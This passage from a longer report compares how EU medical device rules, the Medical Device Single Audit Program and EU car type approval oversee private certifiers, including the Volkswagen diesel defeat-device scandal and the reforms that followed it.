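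The Commission's own evaluation found that the rules were making devices safer, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. It also found that some devices, particularly innovative and niche ones, had become less available. A notified body has to do much the same review whether a manufacturer will sell a hundred units or a million, so the fee per unit is highest for devices that treat rare conditions. A company that makes a catheter for newborns with a rare heart defect may stop selling it. About 90 percent of firms in the industry are small or medium-sized and have fewer products to spread the cost over.

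Much of the delay came from how European authorities ran the system. The evaluation found that designating a notified body was slow, and that national authorities and notified bodies still applied the same requirements differently. Manufacturers couldn't predict how long an assessment would take. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, makes the same complaints from device developers' perspective and says the backlogs affect patients' access to technology.

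### The revision proposed in December 2025

Parliament called for urgent changes in October 2024, after two weeks of intense lobbying described in Medtech Insight's *EU Regulatory Round-Up*. The Commission's proposal, published on 16 December 2025, would keep competing notified bodies under national supervision but change how often they check manufacturers and how other states oversee those bodies.

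| | Rules from 2017 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Expire after five years at most | No fixed limit, with periodic reviews |
| Routine audits of manufacturers | Every year | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
| Unannounced audits | At least every five years | Only when there is a particular cause |
| Joint teams | Assess notified bodies before designation and at full reassessments | Also help to monitor them at least every two years, with no full reassessments |

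Under the EU's proposed changes, notified bodies would review fewer technical files for medium-risk devices. They would have to charge small manufacturers less, and the Commission could set the bodies' fees. A separate draft regulation covers how long they may take and how clearly they must explain their costs, according to Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year.

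There is no comparable estimate of the effect on patients. The Commission decided that an impact assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate, partly because of the time it would take. In 2024 the centre-left S&D Group in Parliament had wanted a thorough one before any revision. Businesses, which would save money, and their associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions to the consultation, and consumer organisations sent one.

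The notified bodies oppose important parts of the plan. They warned in an open letter that the changes would greatly reduce the safety of medical devices, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement by the TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies. The association's managing director, Joachim Bühler, added that in many cases defects would be discovered only after a suspicion had arisen or somebody had been hurt. The notified bodies have an obvious interest, since they sell the audits that the Commission wants to cut, and the association said openly that their economic basis was at risk. TÜV Rheinland belongs to the association, so the industry is now defending surprise visits that it once denied any duty to make.

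The argument for routine surprise audits is still a good one. An audit "for cause" requires some sign of a problem, and PIP's staff hid the signs from auditors for years. The existing rule of one surprise visit every five years isn't very demanding either. If each visit has an even chance of uncovering a hidden fraud, inspectors need two visits on average. The first comes on average two and a half years after the fraud begins, so the fraud would last about seven and a half years. Deterrence is probably more valuable than detection, because a company that expects a surprise visit can't keep the wrong silicone in its storeroom. That deterrent mostly disappears if a manufacturer knows that nobody will come without a reason.

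The proposal has broad support elsewhere. The EESC (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed it by 191 votes to none. But the Commission's plan to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act has failed. Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully covered, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the revision, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

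### Did stricter oversight harm patients?

Industry argues that safety rules can make people less safe by keeping devices from patients they would help. This is clearly possible but easy to overlook, because ruptured implants appear in the records, while patients whose surgeons had to use a poorer alternative usually don't. The Commission accepts the argument and concludes that reduced availability of devices has harmed patient care.

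Neither the Commission's proposal nor the industry's case includes an estimate of how many patients were harmed by shortages or how many were protected by the stricter checks. Both numbers are hard to estimate because the repeated extensions have kept many older devices on sale without the new certificate, which has limited the shortages but also postponed much of the safety benefit. A company that withdraws a product and blames the regulation may have been planning to drop it anyway, or may lack evidence that the product works, in which case the rules had their intended effect.

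The strongest complaints concern delay and inconsistency, and the EU can address both without checking devices less. It would help to set clear deadlines, hold early discussions between manufacturers and certifiers, lower fees for rare devices, and adopt the proposal's faster review for devices that treat small groups of patients. Ending routine surprise audits would also bring savings, but it would remove one of the few checks that might have caught PIP. Before dropping these audits, the Commission should publish how often they have found serious problems that announced audits missed.

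The shortage of certifiers may also have protected patients in one respect. A notified body with a long queue doesn't need to promise an easy review to win customers, as many were doing in 2012. If the revision works, assessments will take less time and more bodies will have spare capacity, so they will have to compete for manufacturers again. Certifiers would then have a stronger reason to be lenient, and the joint teams would have more to do than they do now.

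## The Medical Device Single Audit Program

Of the schemes already in use, the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) is the closest match to a common baseline with national supplements. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use it to share a single audit of medical device manufacturers. Private certifiers, overseen jointly by the five countries' regulators, check each manufacturer against an international standard and, during the same audit, against the additional rules of each member country where it sells. The regulators began developing the programme in 2012 through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), tested it from 2014 to 2016 and opened it fully in January 2017. The EU keeps its separate system and takes part only as an observer.

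### One standard and five sets of additions

The baseline is ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at companies that make medical devices. It requires a company to have procedures for designing products, buying materials, controlling production and handling complaints, and to keep records showing that staff follow them. It doesn't set requirements for the devices themselves, such as how strong a hip implant must be or how accurately a glucose meter must read.

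FDA's *MDSAP Audit Approach* (2024), the instructions for auditors, divides an audit into 90 tasks in seven chapters. Each task lists the relevant ISO clauses, the matching provisions of national law and any additional country-specific requirements. A manufacturer has a full audit at the start, a shorter one in each of the next two years and another full one in the third.

A manufacturer may exclude a country from its audit only if it sells nothing there, or if every device it sells there qualifies for an exemption, as the simplest devices often do. So a company that sells pacemakers in Canada and Brazil can't get a certificate that covers Canada alone. This prevents companies from forum shopping by leaving out demanding countries, although they can still choose their auditor.

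### What the national rules add to a task

Many tasks have no national addition. In the second management task, for example, the auditor confirms that top management has appointed a "management representative", who is responsible for the quality system and reports to top management on how it is working. The requirement comes from clause 5.5.2 of ISO 13485, and Australian, Brazilian, Japanese and American laws contain matching provisions. The task's entry for additional requirements is "None", so the auditor completes the check for every country by looking at an organisation chart and interviewing the representative.

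For other tasks, countries set stricter values for the same requirement. In MDSAP's *Companion Document* (2017), an earlier version of the instructions, the common rule was to keep records for the device's lifetime and for at least two years after its release. Australia required at least five years, and Japan required 15 for certain devices that need specialist maintenance. A company could satisfy all these rules by keeping all records for the longest of these periods.

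All five countries add requirements to the task on adverse events, which are incidents where a device may have harmed someone. The auditor checks the common part against ISO clauses 4.2.1, 7.2.3, 8.2.2 and 8.2.3. These clauses require the company to review each complaint and have a process for telling regulators when the law requires it. National law determines which events must be reported, by whom and how quickly.

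| Country | Deadline after a death or serious harm |
|---|---|
| Australia | As soon as practicable, to the regulator or the company's Australian sponsor |
| Brazil | 72 hours for a death, 10 days for other serious events |
| Canada | 10 days, for events in Canada |
| Japan | The factory tells the holder of the Japanese marketing authorisation as soon as possible, and the holder reports by a legal deadline |
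| United States | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |

These rules don't contradict one another. A company can report a death to Brazil within three days and to the United States later, or to all the regulators at once. The auditor can check one set of complaint files to see whether each required report went out on time. But the regulators have combined only the checking, and the company still has to follow five reporting rules. The rules are intricate enough that the official instructions give the American five-day limit as working days in one place and calendar days in another.

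One Canadian addition uses other regulators' findings. For instance, if a listed foreign regulator or a company in its territory recalls a device because of a serious risk, the manufacturer must tell Canada within 72 hours of learning about it. Canada therefore learns of dangers that its own checks may have missed.

### How regulators watch the auditors

Certifiers in this programme are called auditing organisations. The five regulators assess them jointly, and Ishibashi (2026) explains in *Using MDSAP in reliance* that this lets each regulator make better use of its staff. The regulators first review the applicant's documents and visit its offices, then watch it carry out three audits of manufacturers before they recognise it. At each yearly check after that, they visit it and watch another audit. As in Europe's joint assessments of notified bodies, each regulator has its own patients to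 protect.

However, a witnessed audit is a weaker test than the surprise rechecks in Gujarat, because an auditor will be careful with regulators in the room. The regulators may also audit manufacturers directly to check an auditing organisation's work. That would be a better test, but the instructions don't require them to do it for a random sample of manufacturers.

The auditors are also commercial companies competing for manufacturers' business. *MDSAP Forum 2025 Results*, an account of the programme's 2025 meeting by the auditor DQS, ends with an invitation to buy certification. It mentions a new scheme under which auditing organisations contribute to the programme's costs. The money should help the regulators maintain their oversight, but it also makes them partly dependent on the companies they oversee.

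### Grades, urgent notices and shared reports

Auditors grade each nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, from 1 to 5. A failure starts at 1 if it affects devices only indirectly, as a missed management review would, and at 3 if it affects them directly, as poor control of production would. The auditor adds a point if a recent audit found the same failure, another if the company has no documented procedure, and another if it released faulty devices. For example, if a company has never written a procedure for checking its sterilisation equipment and has released non-sterile implants, the grade is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

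An auditing organisation has five days to notify the regulators of high-grade nonconformities, fraud or a risk to the public, according to Ramakrishna's *Medical Device TGA Update* (2026). In Brazil, such a notice can lead to an investigation, a product suspension or an inspection by the regulator's own staff.

High-grade nonconformities also require a later unannounced audit. This helps check whether a company has fixed a problem, but it offers little protection against a company that hides its problems as well as PIP did. The programme has no routine surprise visits like those European certifiers must now make.

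The full report follows a standard format and is normally due within 45 days. Regulators in the countries the manufacturer exports to can access it (Bouchra, 2026). Brazil's regulator downloads reports directly from a shared exchange, so a manufacturer cannot withhold or alter an unfavorable one.

The common grades also make the reports useful to countries outside the core group. South Korea, an affiliate member, can replace its own on-site audit with a document review if a manufacturer submits an MDSAP report. It still sends inspectors if the report contains a grade 5 nonconformity or at least two of grade 4. In 2025, Korea waived the initial on-site inspection in 40 cases. It assesses its additional requirements separately.

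### What each regulator does with the result

| Country | Use of the audit | What the regulator keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Requires the certificate for devices in classes II to IV | Licensing the device |
| Australia | Accepts it as evidence about manufacturing and usually doesn't repeat the audit | The right to audit any manufacturer that supplies Australia |
| Brazil | Uses it to grant the manufacturing certificate that class III and IV devices need | Market authorisation, and inspections after serious findings |
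| Japan | May review documents instead of visiting the site | The choice of whether to waive the visit |
| United States | May accept it in place of a routine inspection | Inspections prompted by a suspected problem or linked to product approval |

Canada is the only member that has made the programme compulsory, and it replaced its own certification scheme with MDSAP. Brazil's regulator is discussing whether to require the certificate from foreign manufacturers, according to Emergo by UL.

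A manufacturer with a perfect audit still needs each country's permission to sell its device, because the program does not provide common market approval. A regulator may refuse permission because the clinical evidence is poor. In one chapter of the audit, the manufacturer must show that it already has the permissions it needs.

The FDA now relies on MDSAP reports slightly more than it did. ECA Academy's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices* lists follow-up on earlier violations among the inspections that an MDSAP report cannot replace. But in March 2026, at the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, an FDA official said the agency can now close some warning letters based on an MDSAP report. These letters concern general manufacturing failures, such as having no procedure for complaints. The FDA can also ask an auditing organisation to look into a whistleblower's allegations.

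### Results of the pilot

The pilot produced 172 audit reports. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017) compares the results with targets the regulators had set in advance.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that met the format and content rules | Over 70% | 88% of 108 sampled |
| Consistency between regulators' conclusions | Over 80% | Criterion dropped |
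| Reports that every regulator could use for its decisions | Over 80% | 59% of 61 sampled |
| Audit tasks needing correction | Under 5% | No formal requests |
| Tasks for assessing auditors needing correction | Under 25% | No formal requests |
| Length of audit against calculated time | 100–120% | Met in 16 witnessed audits, one of which ended early |
| Canadian licences that the auditors could cover | Over 75% | About 95% |
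| Manufacturing sites taking part | About 330 | 161 |

The regulators had planned to read the same reports and see whether they agreed about the evidence and the grades, which might have been the most informative criterion. They dropped it before the end of the pilot, explaining that each of them reviews reports against different national criteria. That explanation isn't very convincing, since the original measure covered only the common quality-management requirements. If regulators disagree about those, the baseline means something different in each country.

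The 59 percent result overstates the problem. Canada did not take part in this test because it relies on certificates, and three of the other four regulators each met the target individually. Small rejection rates compound when a report has to satisfy every regulator. If four regulators each independently accepted 88 percent of reports, only about 60 percent would satisfy all four. Many of the inadequate reports also became usable after the auditing organisation supplied more information. Even so, 25 of the 61 reports were inadequate for at least one regulator, and the programme later added detail to the report template and new instructions on technical files and sterile devices.

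The two results based on formal requests are weak evidence. During the same period, 15 areas of concern emerged from meetings with auditors and manufacturers, and the regulators drew up more than 80 tasks to address them. They still concluded that the pilot had shown the programme was viable.

### Why manufacturers joined

Manufacturers showed little interest at first. Halfway through the pilot, the regulators had recruited only 45, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. BONEZONE's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Attracts Growing Interest from U.S. Companies* reports that the industry doubted FDA's motives for launching it.

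Canada's decision in December 2015 to move to the programme increased participation, which rose from fewer than 800 sites at the end of 2017 to about 4,700 at the end of 2019, while Canada was making the switch. By March 2026 there were 7,646 sites. The growth therefore reflects access to the Canadian market more than the number of manufacturers that would choose the programme freely. Ramakrishna counts more than 35,000 audits by 17 auditing organisations, and sites in 83 countries.

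One audit can replace several for a company that sells in all five countries. A small company that sells only in Canada has no audits to combine but must still pay for one every year. Its audit can leave out the other four countries' rules, which makes it shorter, but must still cover all of ISO 13485. Ramaley (2017), who worked for the device maker Aseptico, described the low number of participants after the pilot as a "key disappointment".

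In a 2024 Japanese survey that Ishibashi presented, 85 percent of respondents said the programme had let them reduce on-site audits, but only 67.5 percent saw a cost benefit. This suggests that a noticeable minority of manufacturers had fewer audits without saving money. The published result doesn't separate small companies from large ones.

The regulators have responded mainly by trying to make audits more efficient. They revised how audit time is calculated during the pilot and have since introduced remote and partly remote audits. They also reopened applications to new auditing organisations in July 2025, which might bring prices down. Remote audits save travel costs, but an auditor who only sees shared documents can't smell solvent or notice an unlabelled drum. The official instructions sensibly require auditors to examine sterile manufacturing on site.

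Some duplication comes from timetables rather than requirements. Korea lets manufacturers combine its audit with an MDSAP one, but the two schemes' certificates expired at different times, and Korea wanted its report within 7 days, while MDSAP allowed 45. Korea has been aligning the dates, which saves work without removing any safety requirements.

### Does the programme make devices safer?

The pilot's criteria covered the quality of reports, the time audits took and the number of participants. None of them measured injuries, recalls or defective devices. The figures published since then are mostly counts of sites and audits. The regulators planned to release more detailed performance data in 2026, according to DQS.

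The best reason to expect a benefit is that the auditors reach foreign factories that regulators seldom visit, where even an imperfect audit may well be better than none. In 2025, about 21 percent of FDA's device inspections were outside the United States, compared with 65 percent of MDSAP audits. Manufacturers in the programme supplied 37 percent of the device shipments imported into the United States that year, and 59 percent of those in the highest risk class.

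At sites that FDA would otherwise have inspected, a yearly audit by a private company might find more problems than an occasional government inspection, or it might find fewer because the manufacturer is the auditor's customer. Regulators can't easily tell which, because they usually stop inspecting the sites whose audits they accept. Australia's regulator, the TGA, found an average of 2.9 major nonconformities in each of its own audits between 2021 and 2023. But its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* notes that the TGA usually doesn't audit manufacturers in the programme, so this average is a poor basis for judging the private auditors.

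FDA could get much better evidence by inspecting a random sample of sites a few weeks after their MDSAP audits and counting the serious problems the auditors missed. It would need to keep the choice of sites secret beforehand. A few hundred inspections would use some of the time the programme saves, but they would give auditors a reason to be thorough during unobserved audits.

### How the American supplement shrank

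For decades the United States had its own quality rule for device manufacturers, which overlapped with ISO 13485 but differed in wording and structure. On 2 February 2026 it replaced that rule with one that incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, according to King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026). FDA also withdrew the guide its inspectors had used under the old rule.

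The programme revised its audit instructions in the same week. NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026) explains that the new version removes references to the old American rule throughout. Additional American requirements remain in areas such as complaints, adverse events, design and traceability. For example, MedDeviceGuide lists a rule that a company's complaint records must explain why it did not investigate a complaint. In most other areas, the American rule now has the same text as the ISO clause, so a manufacturer that meets the clause also meets the rule.

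Auditors probably save less work than the change in legal text suggests. Under the 2024 instructions, the American rule on management representatives already counted as matching the ISO clause, so an auditor had only one thing to check. Manufacturers may gain more, since they no longer need to maintain two descriptions of the same procedure or prepare for government inspections organised around a different rule.

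Japan had made a similar change in 2021. It aligned its quality ordinance with the 2016 edition, so the programme deleted a Japanese addition to one of the purchasing tasks. In both countries, the supplement shrank because the government rewrote its domestic law. The regulators didn't have to persuade anyone to accept a lower standard, and each country kept the additions it still wanted.

The American rule refers specifically to the 2016 edition of the standard, so if ISO publishes a new edition, American law will still require the old one until FDA amends the rule. Any country that adopts the new edition sooner would then have a different baseline, and auditors would again have to check manufacturers against two versions.

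## European car approval and the diesel emissions scandal

In 2015 one national authority could approve a new car model for the whole EU, whereas the single audit programme leaves each country to decide whether a device may go on sale. The other member states had to accept the approval and could not set stricter emission limits for the approved cars. That September, American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to clean their exhaust fully only during the test. About 8.5 million of the affected cars were in Europe, where none of the 28 national authorities had found the software.

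### Type approval in 2015

The widest baseline was the set of United Nations regulations that grew out of a 1958 Geneva agreement, under which governments recognise each other's approval marks on vehicle components. These regulations cover parts but not whole cars. According to the *Fitness Check of the Legal Framework for the Type-Approval of Motor Vehicles* (2013), a study by the consultancy CSES for the European Commission, the EU had made 57 of them mandatory.

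The EU added its own exhaust limits and an approval for the complete vehicle, which has been compulsory for passenger cars since 1998. The diesel scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which include nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms health. EU law allowed a diesel car to emit up to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under its successor, Euro 6.

A manufacturer that wanted approval went through five steps.

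1. It chose a national approval authority.
2. It chose and paid a technical service, an organisation that the authority had appointed to run or witness tests. Some authorities also did this work themselves.
3. It presented a sample car for testing, often in its own laboratory with a witness present.
4. The authority reviewed the results and issued the approval.
5. The manufacturer then had to keep building cars that matched the sample, and authorities were supposed to check that it did.

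In the emissions test, a driver ran the car on rollers for 20 minutes, following a fixed speed pattern and covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The laboratory kept temperature and humidity within set limits. Manufacturers could rehearse the test many times before inviting the technical service, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

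They could also prepare the car for the test. In the House of Commons Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Tony Soper of the British testing company Millbrook explained that a low oil level reduces friction and a charged battery reduces the load on the engine. The rules allowed both, though Soper agreed that this was "the letter of the regulation, not necessarily the spirit".

### How manufacturers chose an authority

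Millbrook's chief executive, Alex Burns, told the British committee that manufacturers chose an authority first and then asked the technical services in its pool for prices. Soper put the cost of a certification programme at between £100,000 and £1 million. He said cost mattered much less to a large manufacturer than getting the approval before the launch date.

The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) lists similar reasons for choosing an approval authority, including location, language, fees and speed. But some witnesses told the inquiry that a manufacturer might choose an authority because that authority interpreted the rules flexibly.

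A manufacturer could have different authorities approve different aspects of the same car. Transport & Environment's *Type Approval Authorities' EMIS hearings* (2016), a campaign group's account of the inquiry's hearings, gives three examples. BMW had the emissions of some models approved in Ireland and the whole cars in Germany. Opel used the German authority and then the Dutch one for its Zafira, and Mazda used Luxembourg's and then Britain's.

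The European Commission's *Additional analysis to complement the impact assessment* (2016) compared where manufacturers obtained approvals with where they built vehicles.

| Country | Share of EU approvals, 2004–2009 | Share of EU vehicle production |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23% | 33% |
| Luxembourg | 19% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 17% | 8% |
| France | 14% | 13% |
| Malta | 6.5% | 0% |
| Spain | 4.6% | 14% |
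| Italy | 3.7% | 6% |

Luxembourg issued nearly a fifth of the approvals although it built no cars. This may suggest that manufacturers sought out lenient authorities, but the Commission said nobody could quantify the extent of this and acknowledged that Luxembourg's share might only reflect where the testing and administrative capacity was. CSES had concluded in 2013 that "type approval hopping" existed but found no sign that it was widespread.

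A manufacturer refused approval in one country could probably have applied in another, though states disagreed about whether this was allowed. Authorities had to tell one another about refusals, but they seldom had any to report, because a manufacturer that expected a refusal would stop the process first.

The French technical service UTAC was the most open about the commercial pressure. According to Transport & Environment, it told the European Parliament's inquiry that it would have no customers left if it checked what cars did on the road.

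British testers denied feeling any such pressure. Burns argued that a manufacturer gains nothing by getting a bad car through a test, since a recall can cost billions. Soper said his company would earn more if a car failed, because it would run more tests. But Volkswagen risked a recall anyway, and a tester earns money from a retest only if the customer comes back. Burns also pointed out that certification made up less than 10 percent of Millbrook's business, but most of the rest was development work for vehicle manufacturers, which gave the company more to lose by annoying them.

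### Software that recognised the test

A defeat device is a part of a car's design that senses driving conditions and makes the emission controls less effective in normal use. EU law banned these devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

Software in a car can easily detect an official test, because the speed follows a published pattern and the steering wheel hardly moves while the car is on rollers. Volkswagen's software used these signs to run the exhaust controls fully during tests and weaken them on the road. Weaker controls can save fuel or let a manufacturer fit cheaper parts. Volkswagen admitted putting the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

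As Burns told the committee, repeating the same test on a randomly chosen car does not expose this kind of cheating, because the software recognises the second test too. Experts told the European Parliament's inquiry that the software was too complex for advance inspection to be a workable way of finding fraud.

Changing the test conditions works better. A tester can measure emissions on the road, repeat the laboratory cycle with a warm engine, or keep the engine running past the 20 minutes. A large difference in emissions gives an authority a reason to demand an explanation, though it doesn't prove that the manufacturer broke the law.

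### How road tests in the United States exposed Volkswagen

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment wasn't just giving high readings, and a diesel car could evidently meet the limit in ordinary driving.

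The researchers published their results in May 2014, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator asked Volkswagen to explain them. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The two agencies refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a better explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. According to the EPA's formal notice, emissions were up to 40 times the limit.

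These multiples are high partly because the American limit is strict, at about 40 milligrams per kilometre. A car emitting 600 milligrams per kilometre is at 15 times that limit, but only seven and a half times the Euro 6 limit.

About 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States had defeat devices, according to European Sources Online. Volkswagen agreed to a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and to modify most of the cars or take them off the market. It also agreed to spend nearly $5 billion on reducing pollution and promoting electric vehicles.

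The history only partly supports the view that Europe needed an independent second regulator outside its recognition system. American regulators had certified Volkswagen's diesels from the 2009 models onwards, using laboratory tests that the software could also recognise. They repeated some manufacturers' tests and borrowed cars from private owners to check them after years of use, but still missed the problem. George Gillespie of HORIBA MIRA, another British testing company, told the committee that outside researchers, not the American system, had caught Volkswagen.

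Since 2010–11, the European Commission's research centre had confirmed that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Commission officials called one car's results "a clear case of hard cycle beating", and in 2013 the research centre published a report discussing the possible use of defeat devices. The Commission did not investigate further or ask the member states to do so.

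The American regulators' independence mattered most after the researchers published. They could retest the cars, withhold the next year's certificates and seek penalties without the consent of Germany, where Volkswagen had its cars approved. They had also found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in heavy vehicles in 1998, so they had reason to distrust an innocent explanation. But as long as they relied on a laboratory test similar to Europe's, their separate approval gave American drivers no protection against this fraud. In terms of the invented example of three certifiers, the two systems had nearly the same blind spots.

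### What European authorities checked

The European Parliament found that no EU or national authority looked for defeat devices before September 2015. For type approval, national authorities and their technical services ran only the standard laboratory cycle, although the law allowed other tests. Several said they had no method for finding a defeat device. According to *National Technical Services and Type-approval Authorities* (2016), a report by the Greens/EFA parliamentary group, Germany's representative told the inquiry that he had never heard the term "defeat device" before September 2015, which the group found very hard to believe.

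Luxembourg's authority had no test facilities and mainly checked paper reports. According to Transport & Environment, it told a member of the inquiry that it checked 3.5 test reports an hour, or about 17 minutes each. A quick review may be enough if a careful witness watched the test, but even a longer review of the report would not have revealed software that had produced a genuine low reading.

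Checks on cars already in production were also rare. Soper said no authority had asked Millbrook to do such an emissions test for about five years, perhaps for financial reasons. Some states had never tested a car in use. The tests that did happen mostly took place in manufacturers' laboratories and followed the same cycle.

After the scandal, Germany's authority reported that certain Fiat cars reduced their exhaust controls after 22 minutes, two minutes longer than the official test lasts. It considered this illegal. The Italian authority, which had approved the cars, replied that Fiat was adjusting the controls to protect the engine. Transport & Environment says the Italian ministry had taken Fiat's word for this and could give no technical justification.

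Germany could not settle the matter itself, because only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw the approval. The Commission became involved in a mediation procedure between the two countries. WardsAuto reported that the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called for "a kind of clearing authority" for such disagreements.

Action was harder still when one country had approved a car's emissions and another had approved the whole car. Germany had approved the Opel Zafira's emissions, but only the Netherlands, which had approved the whole car, could order a recall. According to Transport & Environment, the Dutch authority said it was up to Germany to report a problem, and Germany was reluctant to question its own approval. The campaign group wants a single European regulator, which may bias its account, but the European Parliament's report confirms that the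 Fiat dispute blocked enforcement.

### Weak tests, weak enforcement and forum shopping

The best-supported finding is that the test was weak. When several governments tested diesel cars on the road after the scandal, almost all Euro 5 and Euro 6 models exceeded their limits, some by more than ten times. In the French government's programme, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their limit outside the laboratory. Road emissions averaged around 800 milligrams per kilometre for Euro 5 diesels, about four and a half times their limit, and around 450 for Euro 6 diesels, about five and a half times theirs. Most of these cars had not run Volkswagen's software, so a manufacturer could pass the test with a car that exceeded the limit on the road without committing the same fraud.

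Authorities also failed to enforce the rest of the law, which the weak test doesn't explain. The EU had banned defeat devices and required cars to meet the limits in "normal use", and the gap between laboratory and road emissions had been known since at least 2004 or 2005. The European Parliament's report documents in detail the authorities' failure to investigate. It also found that no state had penalised a manufacturer under the emissions rules or withdrawn an approval after the scandal. The evidence for weak enforcement is also strong, although it can't show how many illegal devices a determined authority would have found.

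Governments also helped keep the test weak. The Commission and member states were slow to introduce a road test, and Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary blocked an early vote on it. Many states then argued for a looser limit than the Commission wanted. Under full harmonisation, the result also bound the states that had wanted a stricter limit.

Forum shopping has the least support as a direct cause of the scandal. Manufacturers could choose their approval authority, and some witnesses described a motive to shop around. But Volkswagen had its cars approved in Germany, its home country, and every authority relied on the same laboratory test cycle. Randomly assigning Volkswagen to another authority, as the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned pollution auditors, would probably have changed nothing.

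Competition may still have done harm by discouraging every authority from becoming stricter, which is how I read UTAC's remark about losing its customers. Comparing approval rates would not detect this, because all the authorities would look equally lenient. Another possible explanation for the Italian response is protection of home manufacturers. That would call for a different remedy, because an authority can have this motive whether or not manufacturers can apply elsewhere.

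### Regulation 2018/858

The EU dealt with the test and the approval system in separate laws. From September 2017, new diesel models had to pass a road test in which portable equipment measured their emissions in ordinary traffic. The road limit was at first 168 milligrams per kilometre, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. The Commission had proposed 128. For new models from 2020, the road limit fell to 114.4, and the remaining margin above the laboratory limit was meant to allow for the portable equipment's lower accuracy.

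The on-road test is harder for a car's software to detect because traffic varies. Experts warned that software might still detect the test equipment, for example by sensing back pressure in the exhaust or an open boot. The test also excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7 degrees. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to declare any strategy that changes the emission controls under particular conditions, and authorities can treat an undeclared one as a breach.

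Regulation 2018/858 replaced the old approval framework from September 2020. Manufacturers can still choose their approval authority, but other bodies now have more power to check that authority's work. The regulation also contains an exemption for new technology, which became important in the dispute over Tesla.

The Commission assesses how national authorities grant approvals and supervise technical services. Authorities from other states may also review that supervision, as in the joint assessments of medical device certifiers. States must keep approval separate from market surveillance, so that the officials who approved a car are not the ones who later check it for faults.

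Each state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registers in a year, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations, might have to test only 11 vehicles, three of them for emissions. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year across the EU, slightly more than the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013. Outside groups may test cars too, but portable equipment alone costs around €80,000.

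If a car poses a serious risk that needs rapid action, any member state can now use its safeguard power immediately, without waiting for the approving authority to agree. It must inform the other states and the Commission. If the states disagree, the Commission can decide the matter for the whole EU. This power makes the Commission the clearing authority that Dobrindt wanted, and would have given Germany a way to take the Fiat dispute beyond mediation.

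The Commission can also order recalls, suspend or withdraw approvals, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle if no state has already fined them. For 8.5 million cars, the maximum fine would be €255 billion, far more than any manufacturer could pay. The maximum is therefore high enough to deter fraud, but deterrence depends on whether the Commission is willing to impose a substantial fine.

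### Cleaner new cars, but few penalties

The road test made new cars cleaner before the stronger enforcement powers applied. The European Court of Auditors cites figures from the German motoring club ADAC showing that 463 diesel types from 28 brands had met the first road limit of 168 milligrams by November 2018. It attributes this mainly to better exhaust treatment. Manufacturers may have tuned these cars to the road test, so emissions could still be high in conditions the test doesn't cover.

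Repairs to older cars achieved less. Manufacturers had recalled more than 10 million vehicles by early 2019, mostly for software updates. Motoring clubs tested nine of these cars on a laboratory motorway cycle and found that emissions had fallen by only 25 percent on average, to about 590 milligrams per kilometre. Nine cars are a small sample, but the auditors found few other public results.

Enforcement also remained cautious. As of February 2019, no state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. The largest European payments came under other laws, including €1 billion from Volkswagen to Lower Saxony and €800 million from its subsidiary Audi to Bavaria. The Commission opened legal proceedings against eight states, among them Italy over the Fiat cars. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, but under competition law, for colluding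 with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned exhaust.

After the scandal, Germany's approval authority accepted a Volkswagen software update that fully cleaned the exhaust only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In July 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this software was also a defeat device, and that manufacturers could not justify it merely as a way to reduce wear on parts.

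The European Court of Auditors reviewed the reform in 2019, before the safeguard power and the Commission's fines were available. It expected that nobody could assess the benefits of the new compulsory checks on cars in use before 2021, when at least two full years of checks would be complete.

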